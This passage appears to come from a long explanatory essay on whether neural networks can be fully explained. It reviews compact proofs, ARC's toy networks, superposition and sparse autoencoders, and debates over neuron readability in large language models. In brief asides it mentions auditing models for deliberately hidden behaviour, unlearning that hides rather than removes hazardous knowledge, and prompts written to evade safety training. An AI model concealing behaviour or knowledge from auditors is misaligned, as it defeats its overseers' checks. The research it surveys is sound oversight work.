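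Researchers agree that these networks use circles to add numbers, but they still disagree about what the neurons do with the circles and how many algorithms there are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had trained, and found that the neurons in both arrange the inputs in almost the same flat disc. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock version doesn't arise in practice. But by one of Zhong's own measures, the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) are all clocks. That paper also reports that, in artificial clock and pizza data, the formulas for either algorithm explain 81 per cent of the variation in the other, so a good fit is weak evidence for one algorithm over a similar one.

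### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a proof that the network gets at least a certain percentage of inputs right. They judge the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the guaranteed percentage is to the true one. If the explanation has captured how the network works, the proof should not need to check most of the cases.

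The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The head puts more attention on larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1. Given 5, 10, 20 and 21, the head puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so it mostly copies 21.

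The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the others too. Even shorter proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks. This table gives averages for four of the strategies.

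| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Simpler inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| One of the shortest | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column shows how many values someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. For brute force, these are the network's 64 scores on every input. The second proof is a very good trade-off, since it needs about four million times less work than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. After that, even small reductions in work lead to large losses.

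"Length" here refers to the log of all the calculations, because the reasoning a person would read is short by comparison. The measure is therefore closer to the work needed to check an explanation than to Kolmogorov complexity. A training recipe would count as a long explanation because running it takes so many calculations.

### Noise with no pattern

The guarantees become weak because the explanations are only approximately true. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights together. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so it is safe to treat everything else as noise. But multiplying the tables takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one first. The noise in each table was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way the noise from all four could combine,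 and this made the guarantee useless.

A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 1 usually add up to about 10, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for a total of 100. Each further step in a network can multiply this worst-case bound. Yip and colleagues had this problem when they could guarantee only that their rectangles were off by less than 48 to 70 per cent, although the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't accumulate. If so, a network may have a simple mechanism but no short proof that the mechanism works.

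A failed proof can also reveal a gap in an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues turned one of these into a proof, but it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any network they tried. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of their 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force takes. For many of the others, they found specific ways in which the weights departed from the explanation. A tight guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation than a useless one is against it, because, as they point out, the failed proof may have underestimated the accuracy more than necessary.

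### Counting the coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, funded the work on compact proofs but does not think proofs will work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explaining a network by assuming that two parts are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved this.

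ARC scores such an explanation by counting coincidences, in bits. Its example is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 possible settings. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" uses 1 bit, because it could equally have been an "and". With an "or" there, the expected output is "true" three times out of four. The circuit has two halves, and wherever one has an "and", the other has an "or". The "not" gates are arranged so that the halves always give opposite results, which means one of them is always true.

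| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of "not" gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of "and" and "or" gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The score resembles minimum description length, but it applies to explanations of why a circuit behaves as it does, not just descriptions of its behavior. "The output is always true" is a perfect and very short description of what the circuit does, but ARC gives it no credit because it provides no reason why this arrangement of gates should behave that way.

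ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into making it. For the circuit, this limit is the number of random choices its designer copied from one half to the other. However, the bit counts depend on what one takes to be normal. An "or" adds 1 bit only if "and" and "or" were equally likely, and there is no agreed equivalent of this assumption for the weights of a trained network.

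### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's attempts to explain three of them, which read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-made version | Fully explained? |
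|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

After the hand-made version of the smallest network reads both numbers, one neuron holds the second minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the second number is larger and the answer is position one, counting from zero. The trained network does almost the same, but some weights that should match exactly differ by about one part in 2,000, so it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC's explanation of the trained network takes about 40 bits, an eighth of the 320 bits that the ten parameters take up at 32 bits each.

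ARC reached that result by checking every combination of active and inactive neurons separately. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for the network with 432 parameters the checks would take far more bits than the weights contain. The researchers looked for recognisable parts instead. They found one neuron that stores the largest number before the latest one, and another that stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons store similar quantities. The other eleven are mostly too entangled for this approach. ARC used the same idea to design a network with 22 neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time, but most neurons in the trained network have no counterpart in it.

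ARC now also uses a more practical test, introduced in its *Competing with sampling* (2025). Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who understands the network should be able to calculate its accuracy from the weights at least as precisely, without more computing power. ARC would consider passing this test for most of its larger test networks a major breakthrough. Volunteers have since worked out what several more neurons in the 432-parameter network track. But in August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, by ARC's Hilton, still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

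Untrained networks turned out to be easier. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to calculate the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any input. The method starts with the known spread of the inputs and approximates the spread of the activations in each layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for networks with four middle layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Such a network has about 328,000 random weights, which are almost impossible to compress, yet its average output is easier to calculate than the accuracy of a trained network with 432 parameters. The two questions aren't quite the same, but the contrast suggests that the patterns training puts into the weights are a bigger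 obstacle than the number of weights. ARC's method depends on the absence of such patterns, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

### From small networks to large ones

The modular-addition network clearly fails the self-description criterion, because one short sentence describes its behaviour while its weights fill millions of bits. This was expected, since the researchers chose a task with a short rule and trained the network until it followed it. We know of no such rule in advance for a network trained on photographs or text, and the success with modular addition is little evidence that one exists.

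The network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest number in all but 4.7 per cent of lists, and a complete description of its behaviour would have to cover those mistakes too. Nobody knows whether such a description could be much shorter than the weights. If it could not, the network would meet the looser form of von Neumann's criterion. Either way, the weights take up only 13,824 bits, about as much as a page of text. A page can be read in a few minutes, so length is not what makes this network hard to understand.

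This network is also a good, though complicated, example of the build-versus-understand criterion. People can't explain the network that training produced, even though they understand the task well enough to design a better one by hand.

A small network may be harder to explain for its size than a large one, so the difficulty of explaining small networks doesn't show that a network with billions of weights is hopeless. ARC's hand-made design needs 22 neurons for its tidy solution, and the trained network had only 16, so the trained network's neurons may have had to share work that a larger network could keep separate. Some difficulties do get worse with size, such as the allowance that a proof has to make for noise at every step. Nanda and colleagues also needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network that does one thing.

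ARC argues that fully understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. This seems too strong, because a language model may do them in a different and more orderly way. In one case, a discovery from a small network has already helped with a large one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research finding that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model about 35,000 times the size of the modular-addition network, also adds by using circles. The model uses the same circles for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. However, several interacting mechanisms make up what looks like a single addition circuit, and addition is a tiny part of what the model can do.

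## Whether large language models become harder to explain as they grow

A larger network can more easily dedicate separate neurons to each task, but it also has more tasks to perform. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that language models have too few neurons for all their concepts and so represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, and that nobody can interpret those neurons without first separating the concepts. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this view, gave it up in October 2026. Later measurements suggest that larger models use more neurons to predict each piece of text, but a smaller share of their total.

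### Superposition

Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, the tendency of neurons to respond to several unrelated things. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines a network in superposition as one that represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activations.

Two neurons can represent three concepts. Suppose a cat in a picture sets the two activations to 1 and 0, a car sets them to −0.5 and 0.87, and a boat sets them to −0.5 and −0.87. (Neurons in most current language models can also have negative activations.) If the picture contains two of these, each neuron's activation is the sum of the values for both. A later neuron checks for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results.

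| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total for cat | Total for car | Total for boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we treat negative totals as zero, the totals are right whenever the picture contains one of the three things. When it contains two, the totals for those two are half as large as they should be. When it contains all three, every total is zero, just as for an empty picture. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. If each appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 3 pictures in 10,000. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that hardly interfere with each other.

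Both neurons in the table look polysemantic, but a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a cat sets both activations to 1, while a car sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. Each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are only as many concepts as neurons. The two concepts can be separated because the sum of the activations is nonzero only for the cat and the difference is nonzero only for the car.

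Superposition would make neurons harder to interpret. Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network could combine unrelated concepts in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from knowing which ones share a neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Researchers have usually tried to undo the folding by training a second network. This network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which may differ from zero, and is trained to rebuild the activations from that list. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent and hope that it corresponds to one concept. For the two neurons above, an ideal SAE would have three latents and would turn activations of −0.5 and 0.87 into "car". Real SAEs are much bigger. Those in *Automated Interpretability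 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had 64 latents for every number in the layer, and only 32 could be active at a time. Nobody can label so many latents by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate a latent and have it write the label.

SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the resulting loss in performance by converting it into training computing power. When reconstructions from one of the best SAEs of the time replaced the activations at a single layer, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a behaviour through several layers requires several SAEs, which may reduce performance further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied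 that this seemed true to him, though he thought the conversion into computing power was difficult to do well.

Anthropic's circuit tracing also replaces neurons with learned features. For one prompt at a time, it produces a graph of which features influenced which others and, eventually, the model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that these graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a fraction of the prompts they chose, not of the model, and they believed that even the successful graphs showed only a small part of what the model was doing.

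Good labels aren't proof of success either. Heap and colleagues took language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the results. A language model labelled a sample of the latents, and they tested whether the labels predicted which words activated them. In many cases the labels for the random networks did about as well as those for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models than in the larger ones, so this check becomes less informative with size. However, latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained networks became more abstract in later layers. A high score therefore shows that a latent responds to something one can name, which may just be a word in the input.

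*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases involving other methods, including some that intervene on the network. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis ran so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

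### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and previously studied neurons at OpenAI, now argues that most of this unpacking was unnecessary. Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, especially from a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and Olah discussed this network in *Zoom In* (2020), which persuaded many people that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily.

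The Chinese journalist Gao Yunyi (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* ("Overturning everything!") that Cammarata's team now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, and round things suppress it. The earlier interpretation relied on pictures that an algorithm generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. So many training photographs showed cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. The team changed the algorithm so that its pictures activate the network more naturally, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

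Anyone who looks for a property that cats and cars share will probably find one, so the new label would be weak if it covered only those two. It is more convincing because it also covers fireboats, which nobody would have expected from "cats and cars".

*Zoom In* also described a car detector that sends its signal into a group of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he has never seen a second published circuit of the right kind. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars, and the signal goes on to the circuits for each.

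His team also tried to force superposition by reducing one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated concepts together when it has too few neurons, this layer should have become unreadable. Instead, Gao reports that all ten neurons were clear but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence that superposition isn't inevitable when neurons are scarce. But the test covered only one early layer, where the features are simple shapes that have natural broader categories. The result might be different if ten neurons had to represent a thousand unrelated facts.

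### Same size, different architecture

Cammarata and his colleagues originally found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. He attributes this to faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made them look even worse. Engineers have since changed the design of image networks to help deep layers learn. Cammarata applied changes of this kind while keeping the model's size and training data the same, and he now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

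Two networks of the same size, trained on the same pictures, can differ greatly in how readable they are. This counts against any theory that size alone makes a network hard to explain. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could read all of them. A small one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. The large one takes longer to describe, but its parts have narrower and more definite meanings. Gao adds that Cammarata, in response to readers' questions, said better-performing models tend to be easier to interpret.

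Older networks can support the opposite conclusion about neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. AlexNet, which Lillicrap and Kording's argument also relied on, dates from 2012, so Cammarata can say that it has the same kind of fault as InceptionV1. But the comparison is still a warning that a network's neurons may not be the best parts to describe, even if many of them are readable.

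Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to new things during training, each similar to the one before. He gives the example of a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. If he is right, there is a reason for each of the responses of many neurons, but people may have to look at the history of training to find it.

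### How readable the neurons of a language model are

Early results for language models were poor. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated how well a person could interpret neurons in a small model, on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

Cammarata has since done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in such a model can have strong positive or negative activations, and he counts each of these two poles separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He found much the same in models with up to trillions of parameters.

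These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more jobs if weak activations count. Cammarata admits this and asks people to treat the number as a rough guide. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is also a poor measure of progress, because the models, the tools and the standard of success all changed.

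The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. The chosen experts in each layer together have 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

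Whether a 2.9 per cent rise in loss is small depends on the comparison. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Suppose that minimum is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0. A 2.9 per cent rise adds 0.058, nearly a fifth of the 0.3 gap between the model and a perfect one. Bushnaq had made the same general point about SAEs, that a small change in loss can hide a large drop in ability when a model is already good. The result still shows that most of what the model can do depends on a small part of its activity at any moment.

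Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model make a neuron fire and which later parts use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes", the different roles a neuron plays. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also experimented on the neurons and described each in words, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a second AI model used a description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description of a Colorado neuron would pass even if it omitted that the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired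 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Finally, the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult without a good idea of what the neurons respond to.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. They then traced circuits through the neurons. This avoids the errors that SAEs introduce when they reconstruct activations, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

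### One neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

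This neuron is polysemantic in its inputs but has one simple effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases, although a neuron can still do unrelated things on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Changing one fact usually required changing many neurons, but they found that most of those neurons represented something connected with the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

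Part 2 tests practical uses for the neurons. Neurons chosen for their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. As with the edits to attention heads described earlier, steering alone would be weak evidence of understanding. The auditing results are better evidence because the auditor learned something about the model that its developers could have missed.

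### A smaller share and a larger number

The 2.9 per cent result came from one model, so it couldn't show what happens as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) set the same rise in loss as the limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token goes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts.

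In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
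|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families differ mostly because they cover different size ranges. Even in Gemma 3, where the number of parameters rose a hundredfold, the number of neurons needed grew much more slowly.

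A fixed percentage may also allow the larger models too much added loss. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and the unavoidable minimum is again 1.7, a 2.9 per cent rise is only a fifteenth of the gap between its loss and the minimum, compared with nearly a fifth for the model with a loss of 2.0. A stricter budget for the better model would require keeping more of its neurons, so the true increase may be steeper than the table suggests. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data, which makes it hard to attribute the whole trend to size.

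The group also questioned how typical Goodfire's result was. Tigges and colleagues had not applied their method to one expert that handles every token. Counting that expert's neurons too raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to stay within the budget to 12 per cent.

Mixtures of experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons will respond only to those kinds. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity there therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token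 itself.

### What the two trends mean for the criteria

An account of one prediction by the smallest Gemma 3 model would have to include more than a third of its neurons, while for the largest model about a fifth would be enough. This matters for the self-description criterion because the account of a single prediction gets shorter relative to the model's blueprint as the model grows, which is the opposite of what von Neumann's conjecture would lead us to expect.

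Sparsity makes it easier to partially explain a single output, because researchers can ignore most of the model. But it doesn't show that a short account of the model's whole behaviour exists. Different tokens need different neurons, and a complete account would have to include every neuron that matters for any token. It's possible that every neuron matters for some token.

The rising number of neurons needed per token matters more for the build-versus-understand criterion and for the people who have to read the explanation. Suppose a researcher spends one second on each of these neurons. For a single token, the smallest Gemma 3 model would take just under four hours, and the largest would take more than three days of continuous work. A paragraph of perhaps a hundred tokens would take about a hundred times as long. Training the largest model uses far more computing power than training the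 smallest, but the engineers' instructions are hardly any longer. The gap between the human effort of producing a model and that of explaining it therefore grows with size, at least if people explain it neuron by neuron.

People may not have to write or read a description of every neuron in a large model. Goodfire's agents already write the descriptions, and a person who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer could ask for the few dozen neurons that contributed most. This summary would leave out thousands of small contributions, and how much that matters depends on whether they cancel out or add up.

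### Labels are not yet an explanation

Labelling every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model with ten words each would take about 13 million words, which a person could read in four or five months of full working days. The reader would then know what each neuron responds to, but couldn't predict the model's answer to a question.

Olah has compared interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. In his analogy, the network's weights are the program, and a neuron or a direction in activation space is like a variable. Knowing that a variable holds a customer's age helps a programmer a great deal, but the programmer still has to find out what the program does with it.

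The network for the hallway lamp shows the difference. Neuron A counts the switches that are on, neuron B counts those beyond the first, and neuron C counts those beyond the second. These labels are short and completely accurate. But the same three neurons can serve three different lamps, depending on how the output combines them:

| Switches on | A | B | C | A − 2B + 2C | A − B | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
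| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are on, the second when at least one is, and the third when most are. We can't tell from the labels which lamp we have. We also need the weights that connect the neurons to the output, and in a large language model those connections run through dozens of layers. Tigges and colleagues go beyond labelling by studying some of these connections when they trace a neuron's modes. But they describe the surroundings of only one neuron at a time, and explaining a behaviour requires following many neurons together.

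Several well-known researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changed much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments to MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). His own team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. These comments came in October, before Goodfire published its measurements in November. The measurements support several of the essay's claims, which weakens Potts's objection somewhat, but they affect Nanda's less because they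 mostly concern single neurons.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is far below Cammarata's 90 per cent, but the two measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still understand very little of what they compute together. Researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding of a whole network, so Hilton's number is best read as his view of how far the field has to go. ARC's work on its 432-parameter network gives him some support, because naming the functions of several neurons did not explain the network.

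Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Neurons are also only one part of a language model. It has attention heads too, and a shared set of activations, called the residual stream, through which its layers pass information. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need a different tool for each. On the podcast Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he said that the neurons are already fairly tractable, but that a concept in the residual stream may take up several dimensions. In an image model, for example, a rabbit's ears and its face can have separate places within the same small group of dimensions.

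### Which text the researchers test

Any measurement of a model's readability also depends on the text used. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people originally wanted interpretability because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in new situations. An explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail in those situations.

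This objection also applies to the loss figures, because loss is an average over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict. With 320 neurons per layer, a model could keep almost all of its ordinary ability but lose the ability to do something rare, and the average would hardly change. An inspector who studies only the strongest neurons on ordinary text could therefore miss a rare but dangerous behaviour, just as ten thousand random trials usually miss the one bad setting of a faulty lamp.

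The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, the instructions that developers give their models, and prompts written to get round safety training. Some of these might be easy. A disguised request for something forbidden might activate the same neurons as a plain one, and Shone and Dunlap's success with harmful text gives some hope of that. Patterns learned from the prompt look more difficult, because no neuron can have a fixed label for a rule invented for that prompt. For all of these kinds of text, testingthewaters suggests comparing the explanation with what a person could predict about the model's behaviour from the prompt alone.

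## What interpretability research can aim at if full explanation is out of reach

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Both had hoped to reverse engineer language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that job into splitting a network into simpler parts, working out what the parts do, and testing the conclusions. Other researchers still aim to reverse engineer these models, and they disagree with critics of that goal about whether anything as complex as a language model can have an explanation that people could use.

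### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that reverse engineering is the wrong goal because AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists who study such systems rarely start from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain behavior by adding up the contributions of every neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either, and a driver often can't say why they took one parking space instead of the one next to it.

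Their main argument is about length. They doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model probably didn't need to be so complex. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made the same point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in pictures, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

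A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte, so this argument leaves out a wide range of lengths in between. A thousand books of a megabyte each would be only a thousandth as long as the weights, and people could look things up in them, as programmers do in the Linux code. The remark about unnecessary complexity also holds only if a short description would run quickly, and the training recipe for the Go network is short but slow to run.

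Their argument about exceptions is stronger. A compressed account keeps the main patterns and loses the unusual cases, which are often the risky ones. A model may need much of its size to handle cases that no simple rule covers. But this argument also counts against representation engineering, the alternative they recommend in their AI Frontiers article. In this approach, researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, and then strengthen or suppress it. Such a pattern summarises the model even more briefly than a circuit does, so it probably leaves out at least as many exceptions.

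Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, but a 2020 paper found that the highlighting hardly changed when some of the network's layers were set to random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was only partial.

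*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility. What an AI agent does depends on how its surroundings respond, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour may be to run it in exactly those surroundings. If so, even a complete explanation of the network would not tell us what the agent will do next month. This seriously limits prediction but is less of a problem for diagnosis, just as a doctor can find a tumour without predicting the rest of the patient's life.

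### Biology as a precedent

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the claim that faithful explanations must become useless as systems grow. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, whose complexity doesn't deter biologists.

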